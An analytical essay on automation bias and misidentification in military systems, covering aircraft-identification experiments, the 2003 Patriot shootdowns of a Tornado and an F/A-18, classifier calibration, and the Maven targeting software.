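Respondents compared features of a pictured aircraft, such as its wing tips and tail, with a guide to decide whether it belonged to their own country's forces or an adversary's. After five practice rounds with feedback, they did ten rounds with a time limit of seven or ten seconds and some features partly or wholly hidden. In most rounds, an adviser gave its own identification after they answered, and they could then change theirs. The survey described the adviser as either a human analyst or an AI algorithm, and as either extensively tested and trained or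 still in training. The researchers randomized whether the advice was right.

Respondents changed their answers in 23% of the rounds with advice. Horowitz and Kahn focused on how this varied with people's background in AI, which they measured with questions about familiarity, knowledge and experience. After advice from an AI, the predicted probability of changing an answer was 20% for respondents with the least background, 25% for those with a little more, and 16% for those with the most. They interpret this as mild algorithm aversion among novices, automation bias among people who know a little, and better judgment among those who know a lot. They compare the pattern to the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which beginners overestimate their understanding.

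The curve alone can't establish this, because it includes changes of answer whether the advice was right or wrong. A person who changes fewer answers may be rejecting bad advice or good advice. Respondents who had done poorly during practice provide better evidence. Among them, the share of changes that corrected a mistake rather than creating one rose with background in AI, from about half to nearly 70%. Few respondents were at the top of the scale, however, and only 25 of 9,016 answered both knowledge questions entirely correctly.

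When the survey described the adviser as extensively tested, respondents changed their answers most often on the advice of a human analyst, but more often on the advice of an AI when the adviser was described as still in training.

It is also unclear how many of the respondents who followed wrong advice did so unreasonably. They averaged 2.65 correct answers in the five practice rounds, or 53%, where guessing would give 50%. People who have just learned that they barely beat guessing lose little by deferring to an adviser described as extensively tested. The description was misleading, because the advice was right only about half the time. Respondents with perfect practice scores did rely on the advice less, changing 18% of their answers after AI advice, compared with more than 25% for those who got every practice round wrong.

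### West Point cadets and comparable civilians

In May 2025 Kahn and colleagues gave the same test to 236 US Army officer cadets at West Point. They compared the cadets with the 702 people in the nine-country survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. They analysed the easier rounds with AI advice, in which respondents could check the aircraft against the guide.

| | Cadets | Civilians |
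|---|---|---|
| Trials analysed | 516 | 1,592 |
| Changed their answer to follow wrong advice | 20 (3.9%) | 143 (9.0%) |
| Did not change their answer after correct advice | 229 (44.4%) | 718 (45.1%) |
| Modelled probability of following advice when it was wrong | 8.3% | 18.2% |
| Average score in practice | 77% | 52% |

The modelled rates are about twice the simple ones because they have a different denominator. The 3.9% and 9.0% appear to be shares of all the trials analysed, including those in which the advice was right. The model used only the 870 trials with wrong advice, and adjusted for age, sex, practice score, background in AI and attitudes to it. A rough calculation that assumes the advice was wrong in half the trials gives almost the modelled rates. On that assumption, cadets followed wrong advice in 20 of 258 trials, or 8%, and civilians in 143 of 796, or 18%.

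The same calculation casts doubt on the figures for rejecting correct advice. If the advice was right in the other half of the trials, both groups were counted as rejecting about 90% of it. Most of these responses were probably not rejections. There were only two possible answers, so anyone who had already identified the aircraft correctly agreed with the advice and had no reason to change. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that their measure cannot separate distrust of the algorithm from confidence in a first answer.

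The two groups may therefore have differed by more than the gap between 44.4% and 45.1%. If their first answers were as accurate as their practice answers, cadets would have started with a wrong answer in about 59 of the trials with correct advice, and civilians in about 382. Cadets corrected 29 of those answers, about half, and civilians 78, about a fifth. Cadets would then have been much more willing to accept a correction they needed. This estimate is rough because the practice rounds had no time limit and people may have improved afterwards.

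Cadets also paid more attention than civilians to the adviser's credentials. They changed 8.5% of their answers when the survey described the adviser as extensively tested and 4.6% when it described the adviser as still in training. The civilian figures were almost identical, at 11.7% and 11.4%. The difference between responses to human and AI advisers was not statistically significant in either group. The experiment may therefore partly measure a general willingness to take advice from any source.

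### What might explain the cadets' advantage

Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education and exposure to AI may explain why cadets followed wrong advice less often than civilians. But the cadets were also much better at identifying aircraft, which could also explain why they rejected wrong advice. The statistical model adjusts for practice scores and still puts the cadets' odds of following wrong advice at about 0.4 times the civilians'. Five practice rounds are a crude measure of skill, however, so the adjustment may be incomplete. If skill is the main reason, teaching people to recognise aircraft would protect them from wrong advice better than teaching them about AI.

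The evidence for a difference is also weaker than the simplest comparison suggests. In a test that treats every trial as independent, the probability of a gap this large arising by chance is below one in 1,000. But each person contributed several trials, and in the model, which accounts for this, the difference is significant only at the usual 5% level.

Timing is another problem, because the civilians took the survey in 2022 and the cadets in 2025, after chatbots had come into wide use. Kahn and colleagues reply that the aircraft task had not changed and that most people still know little about AI. This rules out a change in the task's difficulty, but not in what young people expect from an algorithm. The researchers themselves attribute part of the cadets' greater familiarity with AI to the three-year gap. The civilians also came from nine countries, and the model does not adjust for nationality.

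The experiment could not measure omission errors. In rounds without advice, respondents gave one answer and moved on, so researchers could not tell whether they had stopped looking because no alert had come. Skitka's students missed 41% of the events that their aid failed to announce, and learning about automation bias did not help them notice more. Cadets who resist wrong advice might still overlook an attacker that their system has not flagged.

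Answering before seeing the advice may also have made wrong advice easier to resist. Respondents had to answer first, and even the civilians followed only 18% of the wrong advice. Skitka's students received the aid's instructions before responding, and they followed 65% of the wrong ones. The two experiments differ in too many other ways to prove that the order caused the difference. But an operator whose screen already shows a track as hostile is more like Skitka's students.

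### Advice about killing

In the aircraft surveys, respondents only had to label a picture. In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024) asked participants in a simulation to distinguish enemy combatants from civilians and decide whether to kill. A robot then agreed or disagreed with them at random, and participants reversed their identifications when it disagreed. Whether the robot was physically present or on a screen made no difference. In a second experiment, participants trusted the most humanlike version modestly more than the least humanlike one.

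Because the robot disagreed at random, its disagreement gave no information about the target. If a participant's first answer had a 70% chance of being right, it still had that chance after the robot disagreed, and reversing it lowered the chance to 30%. But a participant who expected the robot to be competent had a reason to reconsider. The experiment is therefore better evidence that people will defer to a machine whose accuracy nobody has demonstrated than that they would ignore proof that it is unreliable.

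People seem more resistant when the machine's advice is openly moral. *Robots in the moral loop*, a field study of military decision-making, compared a robot adviser with a human one. Participants often doubted that the robot understood right and wrong. One wrote, "I do not trust the morals of a computer." Some distrusted its moral reasoning even when they agreed with its advice, and none described following it blindly. But a targeting system that labels someone a combatant presents its advice as fact, so it may not provoke the same doubts.

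Serving officers might behave differently from any of these groups. Horowitz and Kahn argued that the general public was a suitable sample because there was no reason to expect military personnel to perform an aircraft-identification task differently. The later West Point results count against that assumption. *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* (2025), a study of overconfidence among some 2,000 national security officials, describes a wider disagreement among researchers. Some find that officials share the public's biases, some argue that they should have fewer, and others find biases among officials that are not prominent in the public.

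Paul Lushenko's *AI, Trust, and the War Room* (2025) reports a conjoint experiment with American officers. In a conjoint design, researchers randomly vary several features of a described system to see which ones affect people's choices. Kahn and colleagues group the experiment with an earlier study of cadets by Lushenko and Robert Sparrow, and conclude that military respondents trust AI in principle but take a conservative view of how forces should use and oversee it. Such experiments measure what officers prefer when they read about a system, which may differ from what they do when it gives them an instruction. The pilots who shut down a healthy engine, for example, said when asked that a single alert was not enough.

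## Automatic engagement by fixed rules and by learned classifiers

Under automatic engagement, a wrong label can lead to a false engagement even if the crew does nothing, whereas the students in Skitka's study had to press a button before a wrong instruction did any harm. Engineers can write the classification rules themselves or train a model on examples. The American Patriot batteries that shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18 in spring 2003 used written rules.

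### How a jet satisfies a rule for missiles

A rule-based classifier compares a track's measurements with limits that engineers set beforehand. Take an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on the transmissions of an enemy radar. It flies fast towards the radar and comes down as it gets close. A simple rule might be:

label a track "anti-radiation missile" if its speed is between v₁ and v₂, its height is between h₁ and h₂, its course leads to the radar, it is descending, and it sends no friendly IFF reply

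The track has to meet every condition. Patriot's real limits are not public, but The Cove, an Australian Army website, lists speed, range, altitude and angle of descent among the things the system analyses. Radar emissions can help to identify a missile that carries its own radar, but they are little help with an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on other radars' signals and does not need to emit its own. A track with no radar emissions could be such a missile or a jet whose pilot has switched off his radar.

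These conditions describe how an object moves, and a jet returning to an airbase beside the battery moves much like an incoming missile. Wide limits make the jet more likely to meet the conditions. Suppose, using invented figures, that one missile flies at 600 to 900 metres a second at heights of 10 to 20 kilometres, and another at 200 to 350 metres a second below 5 kilometres. An engineer who wants one rule to cover both may allow any speed from 200 to 900 metres a second and any height up to 20 kilometres. A jet flying at 250 metres a second and a height of 5.5 kilometres would satisfy that rule, but separate rules for the two missiles would exclude it.

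### The Tornado

*Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004), the British Ministry of Defence's summary of the RAF's inquiry, describes how a Patriot crew shot down a Tornado late on 22 March 2003. The aircraft was the second of two returning from Iraq to Ali Al Salem air base in Kuwait. It had just begun its descent and was at 17,938 feet (about 5.5 kilometres). The Patriot crew, who were watching for ballistic missiles, saw a symbol for an anti-radiation missile coming straight at them. They sent an identification friend or foe (IFF) query, got no answer and fired. Their missile killed the pilot and the navigator instantly.

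The inquiry found that the limits in Patriot's computer were very broad because they covered many anti-radiation missiles from around the world. It thought they should have been much tighter, to match the weapons Iraq was known to have. CAPSS (2026), an Indian air-power institute, goes further and says nobody expected anti-radiation missiles in the region.

The missing IFF reply had two causes, one in the aircraft and one in the battery. The ground crew had checked the Tornado's encrypted Mode 4 before the engines started, and the navigator checked the switches in flight. But the inquiry found no firm evidence that the aircraft answered any query during the mission. The most likely reason was a power failure that triggered no warning in the cockpit. There was a procedure for returning without IFF, but the crew could use it only if they knew the equipment had failed. The battery could query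 Mode 4 but had not loaded the codes for Mode 1, an unencrypted mode that all coalition aircraft used. The inquiry counted the missing codes as a contributory factor. If the power failure disabled every mode, though, loading them would not have saved this aircraft.

The battery's communications equipment was also still on its way from the United States, so the crew reached battalion headquarters through a radio relay with a neighbouring battery. They could not see the wider air picture, which might have shown them a friendly aircraft whose transponder was not working.

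The crew had about a minute to decide whether to fire. The British inquiry concluded that if they had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. But they had been trained to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reports that the American investigation found no negligence, because the crew had followed existing procedures and rules of engagement. The British inquiry agreed that the crew had followed the rules, but faulted the rules for not being robust enough to stop a crew from firing on a friendly aircraft in self-defence.

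### "Bring your launchers to ready"

Pilots were already afraid of Patriot. About two days after the Tornado was lost, an American F-16 pilot thought an enemy radar had locked on to him and fired at what turned out to be a Patriot battery, damaging its radar but hurting nobody. Lieutenant Nathan White, a Navy F/A-18 pilot, named Patriot as one of his main worries in his last email home, according to UPI (2003).

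According to Hawley, commanders responded to the loss of the Tornado by ordering batteries to put their launchers on standby. The software could stay in automatic mode, but it could not fire until someone returned a launcher to "ready". The order was meant to give people a second look before firing.

On 2 April, White and another pilot were flying back to their carrier from near Karbala. The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) summarises the official findings. One battery reported an incoming missile to the command centre, which also labelled the track a missile. Seconds later, another battery nearer the front detected the same track and concluded that the missile was heading for the battery itself. Each report made personnel at the other sites more confident that the track was a missile.

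The officer in charge at the command centre then ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." Hawley writes that the officer only wanted the batteries to prepare. But the batteries were in automatic mode for ballistic missiles, so the first launcher to become ready fired. White saw two missiles launch, tried to evade them and died within ten seconds.

| Setting | What happens to a track labelled a missile | What it takes to fire |
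|---|---|---|
| Semi-automatic | The system waits | An operator authorises the shot |
| Automatic, launchers ready | The system fires | Nothing, unless an operator stops it |
| Automatic, launchers on standby | The system can't fire | Someone makes a launcher ready |
| Weapon Safe, added later | The system waits | An operator consents to that engagement |

Under the standby order, crews had to give something like an approval for a launch instead of vetoing one, but they also used the approving action to prepare. The officer either didn't know that the batteries were in automatic mode or forgot. NBC News' *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown* quotes the investigation's finding that "proper procedures for obtaining launch status were violated", but gives no further detail.

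There is some doubt about when the standby practice began. In *Not by widgets alone* (Armed Forces Journal, 2011), Hawley dated it to after both shootdowns. His later account fits the official summary better, because the command centre would not have had to order a battery "to launch status" if its launchers had been ready all along.

If Hawley is right that the track was false, the two batteries' agreement was very weak evidence of a missile. *Machine Failing* explains how such "ghost tracks" arose. When several Patriot radars stood close together and followed the same aircraft, their pulses could create the appearance of a ballistic missile. The second radar may therefore have helped cause the error it seemed to confirm. On this account, the crews fired at a false track, and the interceptor's seeker found White's jet while searching for a target. The official summary says instead that operators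 mistook the aircraft for a missile, but it doesn't explain how.

### Design, training or procurement

Hawley, who led the Army's study of both shootdowns, blames "undisciplined automation", meaning that engineers automated whatever they could without thinking enough about the work this left for people. Operators had to watch a system that was nearly always right and step in when it was wrong, which people do badly. They also trusted the system too much, because the Army had taught them to trust it.

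Hawley traces the fault to the origin of Patriot's automatic mode. Engineers adapted its logic from Safeguard, a 1970s system for destroying nuclear missiles at the edge of space, but Patriot worked at lower altitudes, among aircraft. The Army first instructed crews not to use the automatic mode, but they switched it on against Iraqi Scud missiles in 1991. Afterwards, he says, the Army became complacent, gave crews less training and staffed them with less experienced people. He had warned against relying on the automatic mode in a paper he wrote in 1992, which was unpublished at the time. By his own account, an investigator later told him the paper had predicted everything that happened in 2003.

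The British inquiry called the crew that fired on the Tornado "fully trained", which does not necessarily contradict Hawley, because his complaint is mainly about what the training contained. Crews practised set drills until they qualified, and the inquiry likewise found that they had not learned to recognise false alarms. Unlike the inquiry, CAPSS mentions shortfalls in the certification of the crew that fired on the Tornado.

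The Defense Science Board blamed a wider set of shortfalls: Mode 4 IFF performed very poorly, batteries were cut off from other units, and Patriot's largely automatic operation suited heavy missile attacks better than airspace full of friendly aircraft. The IFF problem had come up in many exercises, and the Board was puzzled that nobody had fixed it. It also cautioned that there was often too little data to establish the exact causes.

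Ding answers the Board's puzzle with a general theory that military software causes accidents when its future users have too little say in its design. Waterfall development causes such accidents by producing confusing displays, hiding dangers that users would have noticed, and making known faults too expensive to correct by the time users report them. Two older theories give different causes. According to "normal accidents" theory, failures are inevitable in complex systems with little slack between one event and the next. According to the theory of high-reliability organisations, a careful, experienced organisation can prevent them.

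The Patriot case supports the third part of Ding's theory best. Testers had found that Patriot could mistake aircraft for anti-radiation missiles, but nobody corrected the fault or covered it in training. Ding also cites Patriot's failure to stop a Scud that killed 28 American soldiers at Dhahran in 1991. The software lost accuracy when it ran too long without a restart. Engineers knew about the problem and had written a correction, but they didn't rush its release because they assumed that no crew would run the system that long. So the same distance between engineers and users can lead to missed threats as well as false engagements.

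But Ding overstates the role of software. A change in how Raytheon, Patriot's manufacturer, wrote code would not have repaired the power supply in a British jet. He also doubts that more experienced operators could have done much with so little time and information, but the British finding that a short delay would probably have saved the Tornado is evidence against this. His other cases do not settle the matter either. They are the *Vincennes*, the collision of the destroyer *John S. McCain* with a tanker in 2017, and one success, the software that scheduled flights out of Kabul in 2021. Its engineers worked closely with users and fixed an outage within 12 hours. However, scheduling a 17-day airlift is very different from operating a missile battery, and Ding acknowledges that the Kabul evidence comes from a single mission.

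The explanations are easier to compare by asking what each remedy would have changed.

| Remedy | The Tornado | The F/A-18 |
|---|---|---|
| A working transponder | Would have prevented the shot, according to the British inquiry | Unlikely to help if there was no aircraft behind the track |
| Tighter limits for anti-radiation missiles | Probably would have prevented it | No effect, because the label was "ballistic missile" |
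| A crew trained to pause and question the label | Probably would have prevented it | Might have helped, but three sets of operators agreed |
| Better links with other units | Would have made it less likely | Doubtful, since the links spread the error |
| Consent to each shot | No clear benefit, since the crew meant to fire | Might have prevented it, by separating "get ready" from "fire" |

No single remedy covers both the F/A-18 and Tornado incidents. Hawley's explanation fits the F/A-18 best, because the officer misunderstood what the automation would do with his order. The Board's explains more about the Tornado, where the transponder was dead and the battery was isolated, so the crew had no other information to check the wrong label against. Ding's is the most useful for explaining why a known fault had not been fixed by 2003.

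The U.S. Army's *Army Announces Patriot Missile System's Performance In Operation Iraqi Freedom* lists changes that match several of these remedies, including satellite radios for battalion command centres and better software for classifying and correlating tracks. Weapon Safe later required an operator to consent to each engagement. But Hawley wrote in 2017 that similar incidents still occurred in tests of new software, especially when events did not follow the script.

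### Would Aegis have spared the airliner?

Automation may have contributed to the Patriot shootdowns, but it might also have prevented the earlier shootdown of Iran Air flight 655. Norman Friedman, a naval analyst, reportedly claimed that Aegis would not have fired on the flight in automatic mode. The Cove is more cautious, saying that automatic mode might have correlated the flight as a friendly track.

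Aegis correctly recorded the airliner's climb and civilian transponder code, but an operator attached the stray military reply to its track. Software that matched replies to tracks by position might not have made that mistake, and it would not have misremembered an altitude.

But the claim assumes that software would have determined the aircraft's identity. In July 1988 the Los Angeles Times' *Beyond Visual Range* described Aegis as automatic except for identification. If the crew had entered the identity by hand, automatic mode would have used the label "unknown assumed enemy", which standing orders required for tracks from Iran. If an officer had loaded that order into the software as a rule, the software would have assigned the same label without an operator.

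It also assumes particular limits for firing. If the crew had set Aegis to fire only on objects with the speed and height of an anti-ship missile, it would have ignored an airliner climbing through 12,000 feet at 380 knots. It would also have ignored an F-14 doing the same, so holding fire would not have shown that Aegis could tell the two apart. If the crew had instead set it to fire on any unidentified aircraft that came within 20 miles on a closing course, it would have fired on the airliner sooner than Captain Rogers did.

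A third possibility is a rule that protects any aircraft sending a civil code. That rule would have saved flight 655, but an attacker could have exploited it by sending a civil code too. The claim is therefore true only for some settings. Testing it would require knowing which settings the *Vincennes* would have used that day, then applying them to both an airliner and an attacking F-14.

### Classifiers that learn from examples

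A learned classifier's limits come from training on examples rather than from a person writing them. Developers collect examples, such as thousands of aerial photographs, and people label each one "tank", "lorry" or "neither". Software then adjusts the model's internal numbers in small steps so that its answers match the labels more often. Developers hold back some examples to test the result.

A learned classifier can avoid the fault in the two-missile rule, because it can learn that high speed goes with great height and low speed with low height, and that a slow object at medium height fits neither pattern. But if none of its training examples shows a friendly jet with a dead transponder descending towards a battery, the model may label the jet a missile, as Patriot did. That gap in the data is harder to find than a limit that is too wide. An engineer can read a written rule and tighten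 one number, whereas developers correcting a learned model usually have to find new examples, train it again and check that it hasn't got worse at something else.

The model gives each possible label a raw score, z, and a common formula turns the scores into percentages:

confidence in label i = e^(zᵢ) / (sum of e^(z) over all the labels)

If "missile" scores 3 and "aircraft" scores 0, the confidence in "missile" is 20.1/21.1, or 95%. The percentages for the listed labels always add up to 100, so if the object is a bird or a ghost track and the list has no label for it, the model still divides the full 100% between "missile" and "aircraft".

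A confidence score is useful for deciding whether to fire only if it is calibrated, meaning that it matches how often the model is right. Of 1,000 objects that the model labels "tank" with 90% confidence, about 900 should be tanks. Chuan Guo and colleagues found in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2017) that modern image classifiers were often overconfident. They also found a simple correction, which is to divide all the raw scores by one number chosen using held-back examples. Dividing by 2 in the example above would lower the 95% to 82%, but the model's output would still be "missile", even if that was wrong.

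A classifier can also be well calibrated on average but dangerously overconfident in some conditions. Suppose that 900 of the 1,000 supposed tanks are in the open and 846 of those are tanks, while the other 100 are under netting and only 54 of those are tanks. Overall, 900 of the 1,000 are tanks, which matches the classifier's 90% confidence, but it is right only 54% of the time about objects under netting.

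Calibration also depends on the base rate. If half the examples in a calibration set are missiles, a correct score of 99% means odds of 99 to 1. To use the score somewhere else, one has to adjust for how common missiles are there:

odds in the field = odds from the score × (prior odds in the field / prior odds in the calibration set)

At the Iraqi ratio of 9 missiles to 41,000 friendly flights, the odds of a missile fall to 99 × 9/41,000, or about 0.02, which is a probability of roughly 2%. The adjustment works only if missiles and aircraft look the same in the field as they did in the training examples.

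### Camouflage and other unfamiliar conditions

Conditions in the field often differ from a classifier's training data. Snow, smoke, a new camera or an unfamiliar vehicle can all cause this, and the classifier's confidence score may not fall when its accuracy does. In *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* (2019), Yaniv Ovadia and colleagues tested several ways of estimating a model's uncertainty on images that they made progressively less like the training data. The estimates got worse as the images changed, and calibrating a model on familiar images did not guarantee that its confidence would match its accuracy on unfamiliar ones.

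An enemy makes such changes on purpose. Since 2024, Russian crews in Ukraine have covered some tanks with large sheds of metal sheeting to protect them from drones. A covered tank looks more like a barn than a tank, so a model trained on photographs of ordinary tanks has had few relevant examples. Developers can add pictures of covered tanks to the training set, but the model will be out of date until they do. The retrained model may also mistake farm buildings for tanks.

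For this reason, reports of success from Ukraine need careful reading. Kateryna Bondar, in *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* (2025), reported that automated guidance raised the share of drones hitting their targets from 10–20% to around 70–80%. Much of that gain comes from the last stretch of the flight, when jamming can cut the pilot's link to the drone. If a person has already chosen the vehicle, the software only has to keep following it. The hit rate then measures how well the drone follows that vehicle, regardless of whether the person identified it correctly.

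To show that a model can recognise camouflaged vehicles on its own, a developer would have to report how many it found, how many it missed and how many harmless objects it mistook for targets. The last figure matters most for automatic fire, and a count of destroyed vehicles doesn't include it.

Designers can also give a model a third answer, "unfamiliar", for inputs that lie far from anything in its training set. This helps with a shed on tracks, but less with an unfamiliar object that resembles a familiar one, as a descending Tornado jet resembled a missile.

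### Missile salvos and crowded skies

Hawley does not want to abolish automatic fire. A person can't judge each target in a saturation attack, when many ballistic missiles arrive together. If a crew has one minute to respond to twelve missiles and each decision takes ten seconds, it can judge only six. The crew could approve all twelve at once, but it would then be trusting the software's labels instead of judging each target. Hawley adds that operators who distrust the automation and keep it from firing in such an attack could let missiles through.

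Patriot's record against missiles in 2003 supports him. The Army counted all nine engagements of ballistic missiles as successes, and the Defense Science Board counted eight and a probable ninth. The Board noted that these missiles were relatively slow and, unlike the Scuds of 1991, did not break up in flight. The record therefore shows that a highly automated system can work, but these were not the hardest targets.

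The case against automatic fire is strongest where missiles and friendly aircraft share airspace. Software applies the same limits to every track, however odd the circumstances, and one bad rule can affect every battery that uses it. A person may know that friendly strike aircraft are returning, or that the enemy has no missile of the type the software has identified. Hawley calls the software "brittle" because it handles unusual or ambiguous cases badly, and these are common in mixed airspace.

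Limiting automatic fire to ballistic missiles, which follow paths that no aircraft can fly, is not enough to make it safe. That limit was in place on 2 April 2003, and although the rule for identifying a ballistic missile may have been accurate, radar interference produced a track that met it. The system would also need evidence from a different kind of sensor that something was there.

Keeping a person in charge does not rule out mistakes either, as the *Gettysburg* shootdown showed. The crew had good reason to expect missiles, since the Houthis had fired dozens at the Navy in the preceding months, according to Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos*. Automation might have helped by blocking the launch, which is the purpose of the pre-launch IFF check that Station HYPO describes. A machine that can only block shots can't cause a false engagement by itself, but it can block a shot at a real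 threat, and crews may check less carefully because they rely on it.

Commanders can also keep friendly and civil aircraft out of the airspace where weapons fire automatically. The Defense Science Board recommended safe corridors for returning aircraft, and the British inquiry thought the Tornado might have taken another route if planners had considered where the batteries were. Automatic fire is much easier to justify in airspace clear of friendly and civil aircraft. Corridors leave pilots fewer routes, however, and offer little protection from a battery that has the wrong map or a false track.

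### Anthropic and the Pentagon

In February 2026, during a dispute over contract terms, Anthropic, which makes the general-purpose Claude AI models, refused to let the Pentagon use them for fully autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that current leading models were not reliable enough for weapons that select and attack targets with no person involved. He did not rule out such weapons permanently, and he accepted that they might one day be important for national defence.

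The Pentagon replied that it had no interest in weapons that operated without human involvement, but must be free to use the models for any lawful purpose. It said a supplier should not decide which military operations are acceptable.

The reply is mostly about who should judge whether a weapon is reliable enough, and it does not dispute Amodei's claim about reliability. The law already limits the use of unreliable weapons to some extent, since a weapon that can't tell soldiers from civilians may be unlawful to use among civilians. But the law leaves commanders to judge how reliable a weapon must be, and Anthropic wanted a restriction that did not depend on their judgment.

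Amodei's claim deserves some weight because a company has little commercial reason to call its own product unreliable. But no published error rate supports it, and it concerns general-purpose models in early 2026. It has little bearing on Patriot or on Phalanx, which already fires without further human action under narrow written rules. Reliability could also differ between tasks, since a model might be good enough at recognising a warship on the open sea but very poor at telling a combatant from a farmer.

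Testing could narrow the disagreement, but it would take a very large number of trials. If a system makes no mistakes in n independent trials, one can be 95% confident that its true error rate is below about 3/n. To show that it would fire on fewer than one friendly flight in 90,000, the rate at which 95% of alarms would have been correct in Iraq, testers would need about 270,000 friendly flights with no false engagements. Those flights would have to take place under the conditions of the next war, including its weather, faults and enemy attempts to deceive the system.

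## AI-assisted target selection

Anthropic refused to let its Claude models run weapons that fire on their own, but American forces were already using Claude to help choose targets in the war with Iran. Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of US Central Command (CENTCOM), which runs American operations in the Middle East, said that people always made the final decision to fire, according to Sandboxx's *Maven AI, which is revolutionizing how the US military engages targets*. Under that arrangement, a misidentified target is attacked only if a person approves it, so catching the mistake depends heavily on what reviewers can see and how long they have to look.

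### From a detection to a nomination

Suppose a drone films a lorry carrying rockets under a tree. A computer-vision model, trained to classify objects in images, detects the lorry, marks its location and labels it. Maven Smart System, the American military's main targeting software, draws a yellow box around the object, according to *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* by CSIS, a Washington research institute. An analyst can accept, correct or delete the label. A wrong label is the easiest mistake to catch, because the analyst can check it against the image on the screen.

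The software then links the detection to other data about the same place, such as an intercepted radio signal, last week's satellite image or a database entry. It can attach a real signal to the wrong lorry, just as a ship's system can attach a real IFF reply to the wrong track. An analyst can catch this error by checking each item's origin and time, if the display shows them.

Next, someone turns the detection into a target nomination. In a Pentagon demonstration quoted in Truthdig's *Palantir’s ‘Workflow’ of AI-Directed Death*, moving a detection into the targeting workflow took three mouse clicks. Staff still have to fill in and check the target file afterward. CSET's *Beyond Targeting* treats this work as a separate stage of planning air operations, before planners choose weapons.

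Software can also rank the nominations and propose an aircraft or missile for each, comparing flying time, distance and fuel. Operators approve or reject targets in Maven's Target Workbench, according to the Ukrainian outlet Hvylya. After the strike, drones or satellites photograph the result.

A commander near the end of this process usually sees a finished file and little of the raw evidence. If an analyst accepted a wrong label at the start, several later approvals may depend on it.

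### Objects, people and files

One program may recognise objects, infer people's roles and rank sites already on file, but these tasks go wrong in different ways.

| Task | Typical evidence | Possible mistake | What could expose it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognising an object | Video, satellite images, radar | Labelling a farm lorry a rocket launcher | A second look, or a different sensor |
| Inferring a person's role | Phone records, contacts, movements | Labelling a fighter's brother a fighter | Independent information about the person |
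| Ranking sites on file | A target database and a measure of importance | Putting a clinic high on the list because it used to be a barracks | New evidence of how people use the building |

In October 2019, American special forces raided the compound of Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, the leader of Islamic State, near the village of Barisha in Syria. Shabibi (2026) recounts in *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* that an algorithm from Project Maven, the programme that later produced Maven Smart System, detected a vehicle that human observers had missed. The ground commander called in an attack. According to the survivor, a farm worker named Barakat, the men in the vehicle were on their way home from an olive press. The strike killed his two friends and tore off his right arm. The US military rejected his claim and never released the results of a second review.

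If this account is right, the algorithm correctly detected a vehicle, and finding it was useful to soldiers in the middle of a raid. The mistake was to infer that its occupants were a threat, which a more accurate vehicle detector would not have prevented.

Ranking has another weakness, because importance and certainty are separate. Suppose site A is worth 100 points if its file is correct, with a 50% chance that it is, and site B is worth 60 points with a 95% chance. Software that sorts by importance alone puts A first. A better score would subtract the expected harm of a mistake:

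score = p × V − (1 − p) × C

Here p is the probability that the file is correct, V is the value of the target and C is the harm if the file is wrong. With C set at 200, site A scores −50 and site B scores 47. However, the formula requires a realistic p. If nobody has checked in ten years how a building is used, the software has little basis for estimating p, as the strike on the school in Minab suggests.

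### Maven Smart System

Project Maven began in 2017 as an attempt to search drone video with AI, because American drones were recording more than analysts could watch. Google worked on it until employees protested in 2018, and the data company Palantir became the main contractor. By 2024 CENTCOM's version of the software drew on 179 data sources, according to the journalist Katrina Manson, whose 2026 book *Project Maven* is the source of much of what is publicly known about the programme.

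*How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare* (Kraus, 2026), a book review, describes how the Army's 18th Airborne Corps used Maven to help Ukraine after Russia's 2022 invasion. The corps sent the Ukrainians the positions of possible targets, 70 on some days and 267 on the busiest. One officer recalled agreeing with the algorithm in quick succession: "Accept. Accept. Accept."

The quotation alone doesn't show what the officer was deciding. The remark would be alarming if each click settled whether a house was a military objective, but it is less damning than it sounds if the officer was confirming that clear pictures of tanks showed tanks, which can take a second or two.

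In the corps's exercises in 2023 and 2024, a targeting cell of about 20 people using Maven matched the performance of one that had used more than 2,000 during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. CSIS cites this result, the best-known measure of Maven's efficiency, and argues that the software speeds up decisions "without sacrificing analytical rigor or judgment quality". But the assessment it quotes gives no rate of wrong targets, so it is much weaker evidence about quality than about speed.

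### What language models add

A computer-vision model produces detections, and a large language model lets staff search and combine them in ordinary language. Sean Batir, formerly Maven's chief technology officer at the agency that handled its satellite imagery, told Manson that language models could find patterns over time in thousands of detections and help analysts interpret an enemy's intentions.

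*AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) describes a larger role for AI. Commanders could ask Maven, combined with Claude, to list a given type of target, such as radar stations or missile batteries, ranked by strategic importance. After a strike, the system could review the damage reports and produce a new list within minutes. According to GZERO Media (2026), Manson put Maven's capacity at around 1,000 targets a day before language models were added and 5,000 afterward.

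This output is harder to review than a box on an image, because strategic importance is a judgement and can't be checked against a photograph. A language model may also summarise a document wrongly, for instance by changing "former barracks" to "barracks". The summary would still read well, so reviewers would notice the error only if they opened the original.

It is uncertain how much American staffs relied on these functions in Iran, because much of the public detail comes from Palantir's documents and demonstrations and from officials promoting the system. These sources are better evidence of the software's capabilities than of how tired officers used it.

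### Published accuracy

Bloomberg reported in 2024 that analysts in the 18th Airborne Corps correctly identified a tank 84% of the time, while Maven's algorithms did so about 60% of the time, and under 30% in bad conditions such as snow. These figures are now old, and CSIS writes that Maven Smart System has improved dramatically since it was assessed in the 2023–2024 exercises, but gives no newer accuracy figure.

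The benefit of software that finds 60% of tanks depends on how analysts use it. Suppose its misses are independent of the analysts'. If both search all the images and either can report a tank, both miss only 0.40 × 0.16, or 6.4%, of the tanks, so together they find about 94%. If analysts look only inside the boxes the software draws, they find 0.60 × 0.84, or about 50%, compared with the 84% they find searching alone. Snow and camouflage probably make tanks harder for both to detect, so the 94% is optimistic.

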